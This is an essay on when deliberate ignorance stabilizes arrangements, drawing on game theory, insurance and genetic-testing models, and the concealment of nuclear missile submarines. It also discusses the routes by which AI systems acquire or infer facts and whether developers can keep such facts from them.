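# When deliberate ignorance is stabilizing, and whether AI systems can be kept from what it hides

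## What deliberate ignorance means and how an AI system comes to know things

A country that wants to destroy another country's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has to find them first. Some of those weapons are ballistic missiles on submarines (called SSBNs in the military literature) that patrol under water. An attacker that cannot locate the submarines has to assume that they would survive and fire back, so the attack is not worth launching. The attacker's ignorance protects the other country, and it also protects the attacker, because a rival whose weapons are safe has no reason to fire them early for fear of losing them.

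Other arrangements also depend on a missing fact. The secret ballot works because nobody can check how a person voted, so someone who pays for a vote cannot tell whether the voter delivered it. When does not knowing a fact really keep such arrangements stable, and where does the argument that it does so fail? AI systems absorb very large collections of text and draw conclusions from them. Can the people who build and run these systems keep them from learning or working out the facts that have to stay hidden?

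### Choosing not to know

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel supplied much of the vocabulary in a 2016 essay, *Homo Ignorans*. They define deliberate ignorance as "the conscious choice not to seek or use information". Their opening example, which the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance* retells, is James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Watson had his own genome sequenced in 2007 and chose not to find out whether he carried a particular risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. No effective treatment existed, so the answer would have been of little use and might have worried him. The sequencing was going ahead anyway, so cost was not a reason to decline the result. His ignorance was deliberate because he could easily have had the information. Someone who searches for a fact and fails to find it, like the attacker hunting for submarines, is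 not deliberately ignorant.

Hertwig and Engel sort their cases by what ignorance does for the people who choose it. It can regulate emotion and spare regret, as with Watson, or preserve suspense, as when a reader avoids hearing how a novel ends. It can improve performance and keep the amount of information manageable. It can be strategic, since a negotiator who has not heard a threat cannot give way to it. It can also help people judge impartially. Many orchestras now hold auditions behind a curtain, and according to the Max Planck Society they admit many more women as a result. The strategic and impartial uses matter most here because in both, one party's ignorance changes how other people act or fare.

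In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, Kornhauser distinguishes several conditions that the word "ignorance" covers. A person may simply lack the knowledge. A person may also have it and set it aside, as jurors should when a judge tells them to disregard testimony they have heard. Kornhauser calls this weak disregard. In strong disregard, the person reasons as if the opposite were true, like a physicist who knows that a slope has friction but assumes it has none. "Deliberate" is also ambiguous. Someone may decide not to learn a fact, or may decide to learn something else and so never get to it, like a student who fills a timetable with economics and never takes physics. Combining these senses gives Kornhauser six definitions, from an intentional lack of knowledge to a very broad notion that includes passive ignorance and both kinds of disregard. Kornhauser does not declare any of them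 correct; the choice depends on the question one wants to answer.

For AI systems, the important difference is between lacking a fact and disregarding it. As Kornhauser notes, evidence suggests that people who consciously try to ignore information do not fully filter out its effects. This is largely why medicine uses double-blind trials, which keep patients and their doctors from knowing who is receiving the drug instead of asking them to disregard it. Developers face a similar choice. They can use data filtering, which removes chosen material before a model is trained and aims to keep the model from learning it, or they can forbid a deployed system to answer certain questions, which leaves its knowledge intact.

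In a double-blind trial, the experimenter decides what the doctors and patients will not know. Banks similarly put up internal barriers between the division that advises companies and the division that advises investors. An AI system is always in the position of the doctors and patients, because its developers (or a government that instructs them) choose what it will not know. When "deliberate ignorance" is used about AI, "deliberate" therefore describes the people who made that choice.

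### Hiding, looking away, and agreeing not to look

Three arrangements tend to get run together under the heading of useful ignorance, and they break in different ways.

In the submarine case, one side hides a fact that the other side badly wants to know. This is strategic opacity, which means keeping a fact hidden from others because knowing it would change what they do. It does not depend on restraint and lasts only as long as hiding works better than searching, so any improvement in search directly threatens it.

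Watson and a recruiter who covers the names on job applications both choose not to look at information that nobody is keeping from them. Their ignorance lasts only as long as that preference does. *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance* (Fath, Zhang and Larrick, 2025) reviews research on evaluators who avoid information that might bias them. Curiosity and mistaken beliefs about how useful the biasing information would be both affect whether people choose to blind themselves. Curious people can more easily stick to that choice when looking takes some effort. Software that gathers and summarizes everything available, without anyone having decided to look, removes that effort.

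Rivals can also agree not to look. For example, two navies could establish an ocean sanctuary, a sea area where they agree not to hunt each other's missile submarines. Each side's restraint then depends on the other's, so each needs a way to tell whether the other has kept its word. The main weakness of such an agreement is that one side could cheat without being detected.

### What "stabilizing" means

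Ignorance is stabilizing when it removes a party's incentive to strike first, to defect or to quit an arrangement. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where people have used the word loosely. Acton (2013) reports three current uses of "strategic stability" in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest is something like general international harmony. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, uses a definition close to the narrowest and adds that secure second-strike forces (weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate) strengthen stability.

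The reasoning behind the narrow sense goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who set it out at length in 1960. If each side's weapons could destroy the other's on the ground, there may be a real advantage in firing first. Each side can see that the other has this advantage, so each has cause to fear an attack, and that fear is a reason to attack first. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and it could push two governments into a war that neither had wanted. Weapons that nobody can find remove the advantage of firing first, because a first strike can no longer destroy them.

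Building on this, Acton defines two nuclear rivals' relationship as stable when neither "has or perceives an incentive" to change its force posture for fear that the other would fire first in a crisis. "Force posture" includes everything from firing within minutes to building new missiles over years, so the definition covers both slow and sudden instability. In early 1962, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. The news seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba.

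The words "or perceives" matter because, as Acton observes, fears about high-precision conventional weapons could lead to anxiety about a pre-emptive strike whether or not the fears are technically justified. The same must be true of AI. A government that believed a rival's software could find its submarines would have a motive to act, even if the software did not work.

Critics object that this concept of stability treats war as a misunderstanding about who is about to shoot, when wars have political causes and the characteristics of missiles are seldom decisive. Acton agrees about the causes of war but denies that this undermines the concept. The claim is only that if relations become badly strained, for whatever reason, it is better that nobody feels pressed to fire first. That seems right, but it means that calling a piece of ignorance stabilizing says only that it removes one incentive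 to attack, and others may remain.

A stable arrangement is not necessarily a good one. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, asks whether stability is always desirable even between nuclear powers. The United States wanted to protect West Berlin, an enclave deep inside East Germany that its conventional forces could hardly defend. As each superpower came to accept that it could not disarm the other, an American threat to start a nuclear war over the city became less believable. Schelling was writing in favor of stability at the time, but in 1961 he sent President Kennedy a memorandum that recommended using nuclear weapons, if necessary, to raise the level of risk and force the Soviet side to back down.

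Within a single society, deliberate ignorance can harm people who had no say in it. The Max Planck Society describes the silence about Nazi crimes in Germany in the 1950s and 1960s, and suggests that people thought it necessary for social cohesion and for rebuilding the country. It may well have helped with both, but it also postponed a reckoning that the student movement later had to fight for. Kornhauser gives a harsher case involving common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Citizens may each know that their government is failing them and still be unable to act together, because none can tell how many others know it. A state that censors social media arguably keeps them from finding out. This stabilizes the regime, and whether that is good depends on the regime.

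### Weights, training and context

In this report, an AI system "knows" a fact if it can state the fact or act on it, given some suitable input. This definition does not imply understanding or awareness.

The systems in question are built around models, each a large network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the model receives examples and produces outputs, and when an output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model trains on text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Training produces a final set of weights, hundreds of billions of them in many large models.

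Researchers cannot simply look up a fact in a model's weights, such as where a submarine is based, and delete it, because the weights don't store facts as readable lines of text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes an experiment on a type of unit that earlier work had taken to hold most of a model's knowledge. Researchers could remove most of those units with little change in the model's predictions. It is still partly unclear where the knowledge is stored.

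Training begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Next comes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected data, such as a large collection of X-ray images for a model that will assist radiologists. Some of the training material may come from another model. In distillation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so the student can learn information from the teacher's training documents without being trained on them directly.

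Once people start using the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so it does not keep learning from its users. Information in the context can still guide its answers, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains. The context is whatever the model receives while in use, such as a question, a pasted document, search results or a sensor reading. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes the weights as one memory and the temporary internal states that the model produces as it reads as another. These states can hold a specific fact long enough for the model to answer a new question about it without any change to the weights. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) further separates what a user types into the prompt from what the system retrieves from outside.

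That last possibility is why "model" and "system" are different words. ChatGPT is a system, in which one or more models work together with a chat interface, content filters and access to the web. An AI agent also has tools, so it can run searches and operate a computer in pursuit of a goal. Such a system can come to know something while in use that was not in its training data. But Augenstein reports that models often ignore a supplied document that contradicts what they learned in training, and that, surprisingly, such a document is more likely to change a model's answer about a fact that never changes than about one that changes often.

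### Four routes to a fact

A system can therefore come to know something in four ways. The submarine case, with invented details, will do to illustrate each of them.

1. **The fact was in the training data.** A model trained on a newspaper article that names the port where a submarine is under repair can later name the port.
2. **The model infers the fact from other training data.** No document states how long the submarine's patrols last, but a model trained on local news of its departures and on families' posts about homecomings gives the right number of days.
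3. **The system infers the fact from material supplied in use.** An analyst uploads a shipyard's purchase orders and a crew's leave calendar, and the system works out the week in which the submarine will sail.
4. **The system has a general skill that yields the fact from fresh measurements.** A system that is good at picking faint signals out of noise processes new recordings from underwater microphones and marks where the submarine passed.

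The first route, training, is less dependable than it sounds. A model can reliably produce a fact only if its training data included the fact in varied forms, according to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), and a model that has learned "A is B" does not automatically answer that B is A. A model may learn nothing usable from a single mention in a vast training set. It is also hard to test whether a model knows a fact, since it may fail one question about the fact and answer another.

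Researchers call the second route out-of-context reasoning, because none of the facts that support the conclusion appear in the prompt. Experiments have to determine how well models do this. If they can do it at all, a model might still infer a secret after every document that states it has been deleted, so someone also has to decide which harmless-looking documents would together reveal it.

The third route does not require the weights to contain more about submarines than any literate reader knows, because the clues arrive with the question. Careful selection of the training data does not keep those clues out, and whoever controls the system's inputs controls this route.

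The fourth route depends on a different sort of knowledge. Kornhauser draws on a distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something, such as riding a bicycle, which a person can do without holding any particular belief about bicycles. Skill at signal processing is know-how of this kind. It can't be removed by deleting a sentence, and since the skill that picks out a submarine may also serve to study earthquakes or clean up a medical scan, removing it could hinder that work too. This route is not sharply separate from the third, since in both cases the decisive material arrives during use. But in the third, the facts were already in records, such as purchase orders and leave calendars, that somebody wrote and could have locked away. The submarine's position at noon was in no record until the system processed the sound, and a navy has far less control over the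 noise its submarines make than over its paperwork.

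## How more information can leave everyone worse off

A person who decides alone cannot lose by receiving free information because, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020), they can always ignore it. Suppose a dealer draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and Ann wins $6 if she names its color and nothing otherwise. She wins $3 on average if she guesses, and $6 every time if she may look first. If looking didn't help her, she could still guess and average $3.

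The statistician David Blackwell made this idea exact in 1953. In his setting, a decision-maker sees a signal that depends on an unknown state of the world (here the color) and picks an action for each signal. One source of signals is a garbling of another if adding noise to the other would reproduce it. For example, a friend who peeks at the card but misreports it one time in ten supplies a garbling of the card itself. Blackwell proved that, with finitely many states and signals, one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Half of the proof is the point about ignoring things, since whoever has the clean signal can add the noise privately and then copy any plan open to the holder of the noisy one. The other half is harder, and it implies that when neither source is a garbling of the other, each is better for some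 decision.

All of this assumes that nothing else changes when Ann gets the signal. The card stays the same, but a competitor might change its behavior. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes two firms that sell the same good. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 12 minus the total quantity on sale and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their quantities without seeing each other's choice, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own. The leader produces 6, the follower's best reply is 3, and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned without seeing the leader's output.

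The follower could ignore what it sees and produce 4, as before, but with 6 already on the market, that would push the price down to 2 and earn it only 8. The leader can work this out too, so a promise to ignore the information is not credible. The single-person argument fails here because ignoring the information does not restore the follower's old profit. The leader produced only 4 before because it knew the follower could not see its output.

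### A card game that both players lose by looking

The leader gained from the follower's information, but nobody gains in a game from *'I Don't Want to Know !'* by Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell. A dealer again draws a red or black card. Ann guesses its color aloud, and then Bob guesses. If they name the same color, each receives $2, right or wrong. If they name different colors, whoever is right receives $6 and the other gets nothing. The table lists Ann's payoff first, then Bob's.

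| Ann's guess, Bob's guess | Neither has seen the card (average) | Both know that it is red |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Red, black | 3, 3 | 6, 0 |
| Black, red | 3, 3 | 0, 6 |
| Black, black | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

When neither has seen the card, it doesn't matter which color Ann names. Bob then does best to name the other color, because an even chance of $6 is worth $3 on average and agreeing with her pays only $2. Each of them expects $3.

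When both know that the card is red, Bob says "red" whatever Ann has said. If she said "red", he gets $2 instead of nothing, and if she said "black", he gets $6 instead of $2. Ann can foresee this, so she says "red" too, and they get $2 each. They would still get more on average if they named different colors, but one of them would have to knowingly give the wrong answer and get nothing.

The payoffs also depend on who looks and whether the other player knows. If Ann alone looks and Bob knows it, he learns the color from her guess and copies it, and both get $2. If she looks without his knowing, he names the other color as usual and she collects $6 every time. Compared with not looking, she gains $3 on average by looking secretly and loses $1 by looking openly. Because Bob guesses second, he gains from looking even when Ann knows about it. If he alone looks, he averages $4 and her average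 falls to $1. She would then prefer to look too, which brings them both to $2. So the $3 outcome, the best the two can jointly get, lasts only if something stops them from looking, such as a dealer who keeps the card in a sealed envelope.

### Games in which knowing more is safe

Bassan and colleagues report that information can affect players' payoffs in almost any pattern. It can benefit both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who does not, or it can harm both. The only exception is zero-sum games, where one player wins what the other loses, and even there the players must share the same beliefs about the odds. Small departures from either requirement are enough to make a player refuse information.

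Zero-sum games are an exception because, under mild conditions, each player has a strategy that secures a certain average payoff no matter what the opponent does. A player who learns something new can ignore it and keep using that strategy, and the opponent's reaction cannot undo the guarantee. Ann's $3 was not guaranteed in this way, since it depended on Bob choosing the other color. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that this exception holds for a wide range of zero-sum games, including games with infinitely many possible actions. Nuclear rivalry is far from zero-sum, since both sides would lose a war.

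*Positive value of information in games* identifies another class of games in which more information benefits everyone. In these games, one outcome is at least as good for every player as any other. If the players disagree about which of the good outcomes is best, there is some game with the same range of payoffs in which at least one of them would rather know less. Bertschinger and colleagues studied small changes in how much players know. They found that unless one restricts in advance which changes to allow, nearly every game has some small increase in a player's information that leaves that player worse off.

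In *The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991), the game theorist Abraham Neyman objects to this way of speaking. He argues that the usual examples illegitimately compare the outcomes of two different games, one in which a player has the information and one in which the player lacks it. He instead places both situations inside a single larger game and shows that a player who alone learns more cannot end up worse off. The objection is a good one, but it explains the harm more than it removes it. Ann loses if she looks openly and gains if she looks secretly, so the harm comes from Bob knowing that she knows. People who want the benefits of ignorance therefore have to show others that they are ignorant, and anyone who can fake ignorance has a reason to do so.

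### The private temptation to learn

People in a large population can't watch each other the way the two people in the card game can. In *A knowledge curse*, Basu and Weibull (2024) study people who meet in pairs and choose between two actions, A and B. The payoffs depend on whether the moon is in phase 1 or phase 2, which are equally likely. The table shows one person's payoffs.

| Own choice, other person's choice | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Average |
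|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 102 | 53 |
| A, B | 101 | 1 | 51 |
| B, A | 1 | 103 | 52 |
| B, B | 98 | 2 | 50 |

People who do not know the phase can only compare average payoffs. On average, A is better whatever the other person does, so everyone plays A and averages 53. Once people can tell the phases apart, A remains the better choice in phase 1, where a pair who both play it get 4 each. In phase 2, B is always one point better, and if both switch to it, they get 2 each. The average then falls from 53 to 3, although no one has gained a new option.

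The incentive that brings this about is small. A person who knows the phase averages 53.5 instead of 53 if everyone else is ignorant of it, and 3 instead of 2.5 if everyone else knows it. The gain is also half a point for every mixture in between. People will therefore learn the phase if doing so costs less than half a point and stay ignorant if it costs more. An invention that cut the cost of learning from 0.6 to 0.4 points would leave each of them about 50 points worse off.

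Basu and Weibull deliberately chose extreme numbers, and they do not suggest that knowledge usually leaves everyone worse off. Their practical example is an epidemic with several strains of a virus. People who can't tell the strains apart may all wear masks, because protection against the average strain is worth the discomfort. Once tests identify the milder strains, some people will stop wearing them, even where public health would have been better if everyone had continued.

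In this model, ignorance can survive even if learning is free, as long as ignorant people deal mostly with one another and so share the high payoffs among themselves. But Basu and Weibull point out that a person who has learned something can hardly become ignorant again, so a population that has begun to learn may not return to ignorance.

### Do people see the advantage of not knowing?

Lab experiments suggest that people can forgo information strategically, at least when they are explicitly offered the choice. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) paired participants and showed each pair two games, one of which they would play. Each participant chose whether to learn, at no cost, which game it was, and the experimenters told the other player about this choice before play began. In one version of the experiment, both games involved common interests.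 In another, both involved conflicting interests, and in the third, there was one of each.

The participants recognized that information could have a negative value, because giving it up could lead the other player to cooperate more. They refused information in the pattern that theory predicts for rational players.

An earlier experiment suggests that people are slow to see the advantage of not knowing. In *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010), a proposer and a responder bargained by stating demands in turn. A responder who sees that the proposer has demanded nearly everything can only accept the remainder or get nothing, much like the firm that watches its competitor produce 6. But the responder could commit beforehand not to see the demand, which removes the proposer's reason to demand so much. Participants learned to make this commitment, but only after substantial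 time.

The 2025 design removed two difficulties that people face elsewhere. The experimenters truthfully announced each refusal of the information, so no one had to wonder whether a partner had secretly found out, and participants who refused it could not get it later. The results therefore show that people can use ignorance when an honest third party vouches for it, but governments and companies often have no such third party.

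### News that arrives before the insurance

Information can also do harm when no one is trying to outwit anyone. Suppose two people have $100 each, and one of them, equally likely to be either, is about to lose everything. Each values wealth at its square root, so an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. If they agree beforehand to share whatever is left, each will have $50 for certain, which is worth √50, or about 7.07. If someone names the loser before they can agree, the other person has no reason to share and keeps $100, worth 10, while the loser has nothing, worth 0. Before the announcement, each could therefore expect an average of only 5.

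The announcement left the total at 100 and each person's average share at 50, but it removed the chance to insure, because people cannot insure against something that is no longer uncertain. A sure 25 would also be worth 5 to them, so each would pay up to half of the guaranteed 50 to keep the name secret until they had signed. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, although *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first.

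Timing matters, because hearing the name changes nothing if the two people have already agreed to share. Hatchondo cites a possible case from the financial markets. The US Federal Reserve normally announces interest-rate changes on dates known in advance, and trading in interest-rate futures is unusually heavy the day before. In January and April 2001 it cut rates without warning, and researchers found no such surge. If some of the usual trading comes from firms protecting themselves against a rate change, the surprise cuts left them no chance to do so.

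The effect reverses if a warning lets people reduce the damage enough. Suppose the person who hears that the loss is coming can save 18 of the 100. The early announcement is then better than sharing in ignorance, because the average of 10 and √18 is about 7.12, slightly more than 7.07. *The Two Faces of Information* makes the general point that public information helps people protect themselves but weakens the protection they can buy from one another. The two do best if they sign the agreement before hearing the news, because they can then share a larger remainder.

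### Genetic tests

Health insurance spreads this kind of risk over many people. In *Medical Testing and Insurance Markets*, Rees (2004) imagines a population in which anyone could lose €100,000. One person in ten has a 50% chance of the loss and everyone else has a 1% chance, but neither insurers nor customers can tell who is in which group. The average chance is 5.9%, so competing insurers sell full cover for €5,900.

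Suppose a genetic test now reveals each person's risk, and insurers can see the results. Premiums become €50,000 for the tenth at high risk and €1,000 for the rest. The average is still €5,900, but anyone who dislikes risk would refuse the test even if it were free. Rees gives the example of a customer with an income of €60,000 and logarithmic utility (another way of making an extra euro matter less to the rich). For this customer, taking the test and paying whatever premium follows is as bad as losing about €4,700 for certain. In an older survey that Hatchondo cites, 57% of people from families with a hereditary risk of breast and ovarian cancer declined a free test for the gene, and fear of losing health insurance was among their reasons.

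By the time Rees wrote, most US states had passed laws letting customers keep their test results from insurers. In the model, this remedy does not bring back the €5,900 policy. Customers who have learned that their risk is low can see that they are paying nearly six times what they cost the insurer. A competitor can offer €70,000 of cover for €750, which appeals to them but is too little cover for people at high risk. The competitor expects to pay out €700 per policy and keeps €50. The original insurer is left with the high-risk customers and cannot keep offering the common policy.

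The market then settles on two policies. High-risk customers pay €50,000 for full cover. Low-risk customers can buy only partial cover, for example €20,000 of cover for €200, because a more generous policy at that rate would attract the high-risk group. If insurers could see everyone's risk, the low-risk group would have full cover for €1,000 and the high-risk group would be no worse off. So keeping only the insurers ignorant gives a worse result than letting everyone know. The shared policy worked because neither customers nor insurers knew who was high-risk.

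As in the two-person example, a test is more attractive if people can act on a bad result. Suppose a €10,000 treatment cuts the high risk from 50% to 25%. The average cost per person, including treatment, falls from €5,900 to €4,400, so someone who could insure against the result before taking the test would save €1,500. Rees calculates that even without that insurance, the customer with €60,000 would choose to take the test if treatment cut the risk to 25% or less.

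The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed this kind of insurance, compulsory for anyone who wants a test. Rees doubts that it would spread the risk across the whole population, because many people already know something about their risk from their family history. Insurers who could see that history would charge higher-risk families more, and insurers who couldn't would again attract too many high-risk customers.

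### When silence gives the answer away

Ignorance can also break down without spying, if people with good news are free to prove it.

Suppose five customers would cost an insurer €1,000, €2,000, €3,000, €4,000 and €5,000, and each can prove it with a certificate. If nobody shows a certificate, the insurer charges everyone the average, €3,000. The two cheapest customers then have a reason to show theirs. The average cost of the remaining three is €4,000, so the €3,000 customer does the same. That leaves two people with an average of €4,500, so the €4,000 customer also shows a certificate. The last customer pays €5,000 even without showing one, because only someone with the highest cost would still withhold it. Economists call this process unravelling.

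Rees describes a version in which customers first decide whether to take the test. Insurers cannot tell who has taken it, but customers may report their results. Suppose insurers offer the €1,000 policy to anyone who shows a good result and the €50,000 policy to everyone else. An untested person then loses nothing by taking the test, because after a bad result she can keep quiet and pay the €50,000 she would have paid anyway, and after a good one she saves €49,000. So everyone takes the test except those who already know they are at high risk, and insurers are right to treat silence as a bad result.

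Rees regards this as reassuring because people get tested, everyone has full cover, and a tax on the cheap policies could compensate the unlucky. That view is reasonable if the test already exists and the government is willing to levy the tax. But untested people have nothing to lose by taking the test only because the €5,900 policy is no longer available. Before anyone could take a test, everyone would have preferred to keep that policy.

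A law that lets insurers see test results only with the customer's consent does not stop unravelling, because people with good results are eager to consent. Silence protects people only if it has a likely explanation other than a bad result, such as many of them being unable to get tested, or if nobody can prove their results. A complete ban on showing results would prevent such proof, but customers would still know their own risk, and the common policy would fail as it did when only insurers were ignorant.

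### Four conditions for stabilizing ignorance

These models are small and use invented numbers. They cannot show whether any real arrangement is stable, but they do show where to look for weaknesses. Ignorance can be stabilizing if four conditions hold.

1. Learning the fact would prompt harmful action. Players who learned the phase of the moon switched to B, and the lucky person in the two-person example stopped sharing. If people would mainly use the fact to prevent damage, as with a treatable genetic risk, ignorance only leaves them worse prepared.

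2. The people who might react can see that the ignorance is real. The leading firm held back only while it was sure that the other firm could not see its output. This condition can fail even when nobody has learned anything, as with a government that wrongly believes a rival can find its submarines. It matters less in a large population like Basu and Weibull's, where no one responds to what a particular stranger knows.

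3. Nobody can cheaply learn the fact in private. A secret look at the card doubled Ann's winnings, and in Basu and Weibull's population a gain of half a point was enough to ruin everyone. The benefit that people share from ignorance may be enormous and still not protect it, because each of them compares only the private gain with the private cost.

4. Silence does not give the fact away. If people with good news can prove it, everyone else's silence becomes evidence. The secret ballot avoids this because a voter who would be glad to show how he voted has no means of proving it.

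## Hidden missile submarines and ocean sanctuaries

Missile submarines on patrol come close to meeting these four conditions. An enemy would use a boat's position to sink it, and finding it takes a navy months of expensive searching. Navies keep quiet about their patrols whether or not they think their boats are safe, so an enemy learns nothing from their silence. The second condition is the hardest to maintain, because governments must keep believing that nobody can find the boats.

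### Why neither side gains by firing first

Suppose country A is considering a surprise attack on country B. B keeps some nuclear missiles in underground silos, whose positions A knows, and others on four hidden submarines. A single submarine that A misses can destroy many of A's cities, so A has no reason to attack unless it expects to destroy all four.

In the 1960s, American planners defined unacceptable damage as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, according to *SSBN Survivability* (1982), a thesis by Hayes, a US Navy officer. Enough American weapons had to survive a Soviet attack to inflict that damage. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, also suggested that deterrence would be stronger if both sides had a force that could do this. On that view, the United States had an interest in the safety of Soviet weapons.

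Suppose B's radar shows missiles coming, but the warning may be false. If all of B's weapons are in silos, it has to launch them within minutes or risk losing them, a predicament strategists call "use or lose". If some are on hidden submarines, B can wait to find out whether the attack is real, because the submarines will still be there afterwards. A knows this too, which eases the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

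This works only if the boats can still receive orders, as Stefanick points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). It also leaves everyone's cities exposed. Hayes reproduces a chart in which both superpowers are best off when their weapons are safe and their populations vulnerable.

### The arithmetic of finding every boat

Suppose A finds each of B's four boats with probability p and destroys every boat it finds. If finding one boat makes it no easier to find the next, the chance of finding all four is p⁴.

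| Chance of finding any one boat | Chance of finding all four | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 41% | 59% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 81% | 19% | 0.2 |

An attacker with a 95% chance of finding each of four submarines would still face retaliation about one time in five. To be 99% sure of finding all four, it would need a 99.75% chance of finding each one.

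A larger fleet is also harder to wipe out. If A has an 80% chance of catching each boat, it has an 11% chance of catching all of ten boats and a 64% chance of catching both of two. A treaty that cut each fleet from ten boats to two would therefore make a first strike more tempting, even though it would look like progress toward disarmament. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), warned that thinking about surprise attack can reverse the conclusions of ordinary disarmament reasoning, because deterrence depends on how many missiles would survive the attack.

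The multiplication is also valid only if finding one boat doesn't change the chance of finding another. Suppose A has a new satellite radar with a 30% chance of revealing every submerged boat and a 70% chance of revealing none. A's chance of finding any given boat is still 30%, as in the first row of the table, but its chance of finding all four is now 30% instead of 0.8%.

A milder case is probably more realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A has such a method and a 90% chance that it must hunt the boats one by one, with a 30% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all four is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or 10.7%. Six more boats would lower it only to about 10%, because extra boats protect B if A must find each one separately but do little against a method that works on all of them. Using different kinds of boat in different oceans would help more, as would keeping other weapons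 on land.

A 10% or 30% chance of success would deter almost any government. But A could test its radar in peacetime by following B's boats for months. If it had tracked all four since the spring, it would no longer have to guess whether the radar worked.

### How long a search takes

Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, estimates what a real hunt would involve. In the scenario, five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometers, roughly the area that either Russia or China uses. Ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt ships and other submarines, search for them. Each missile submarine keeps to its own region of 600,000 square kilometers, and the Americans know the boundaries and send two hunters to each region. A hunter moves at 10 kilometers an hour and always detects a missile submarine within 10 kilometers on either side.

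Two hunters then cover 400 square kilometers an hour. If the missile submarines stood still, the hunters would find all five within 63 days. But the submarines can move into water that the hunters have already searched, so it takes about 180 days to reach a 95% chance of finding any given one. The chance of finding all five by then is 0.95⁵, or 77%. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10%, and there is a 28% chance that the hunters have found just one or two.

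These assumptions favor the hunters, who raise no false alarms and meet no resistance. Even if they held, 77% would overstate the danger of a first strike, because it counts every boat found at any time in the six months. Finding a boat in the third week doesn't help an attacker in the twentieth unless someone has followed it since. Following a submarine secretly is difficult because the hunter has to rely on passive sonar, underwater microphones that only listen and that give the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. To work out the distance by maneuvering, the hunter must be faster than the submarine and stay quiet at that speed.

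The US Navy once had that advantage. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled of Soviet missile submarines that the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were." The Navy could often start following a boat as it left port, so it didn't have to search for it. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead over Russia or China.

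Jeremiah's recollection seems to count against the argument that hidden submarines keep the peace. If he was right, the Soviet Union had largely lost the ability to hide its submarines, and no war followed. The most likely explanation is that it kept most of its nuclear strength in land-based missiles, so finding its submarines would not have disarmed it. A country whose submarines can be found may still be safe if its other weapons would survive an attack, but a country that depends mainly on submarines lacks that protection.

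### Bastions and the sanctuaries that nobody agreed to

The Soviet navy responded to American submarine hunting by keeping its missile submarines close to home, in seas it could defend with ships, aircraft, mines and attack submarines. Western analysts called these areas bastions. As missile ranges grew, the boats could threaten the United States from inside these bastions. Russia is still thought to use the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk as bastions, and China uses parts of the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. American boats instead patrol tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean, mostly without escorts.

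In the 1980s the United States sent attack submarines toward the bastions. According to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, this led the Soviets to keep their best attack submarines at home as guards instead of sending them against American naval forces. Threatening the missile submarines was therefore useful in a conventional war even if American submarines never sank one, which gave the US Navy a reason to oppose any promise to stay out of the bastions.

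An ocean sanctuary would have given missile submarines protection similar to a bastion's, but by agreement rather than force. The physicist Richard Garwin, whose work Hayes summarizes, wrote in 1972 that missile submarines were probably safe enough already, but that sanctuaries would calm "exaggerated fears" of a sudden advance in detection. Each side would keep its submarine hunters and underwater surveillance out of large areas where the other side's missile submarines patrolled. In a conventional war, missile submarines on their way to a sanctuary would have safe passage, and they could prove what they were by traveling on the surface or towing a buoy that gave off an identifying signal.

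Compliance would have been unusually easy to check in one respect, because the country that owned a sanctuary would search for trespassers itself, in waters it could reach, with as many aircraft and ships as it chose to pay for. Proving a violation to anyone else would have been harder. Hayes expected complaints to go to the commission that already handled disputes over the superpowers' arms treaties, where the accused country could deny everything. The likely penalty for repeated trespassing was the end of the agreement.

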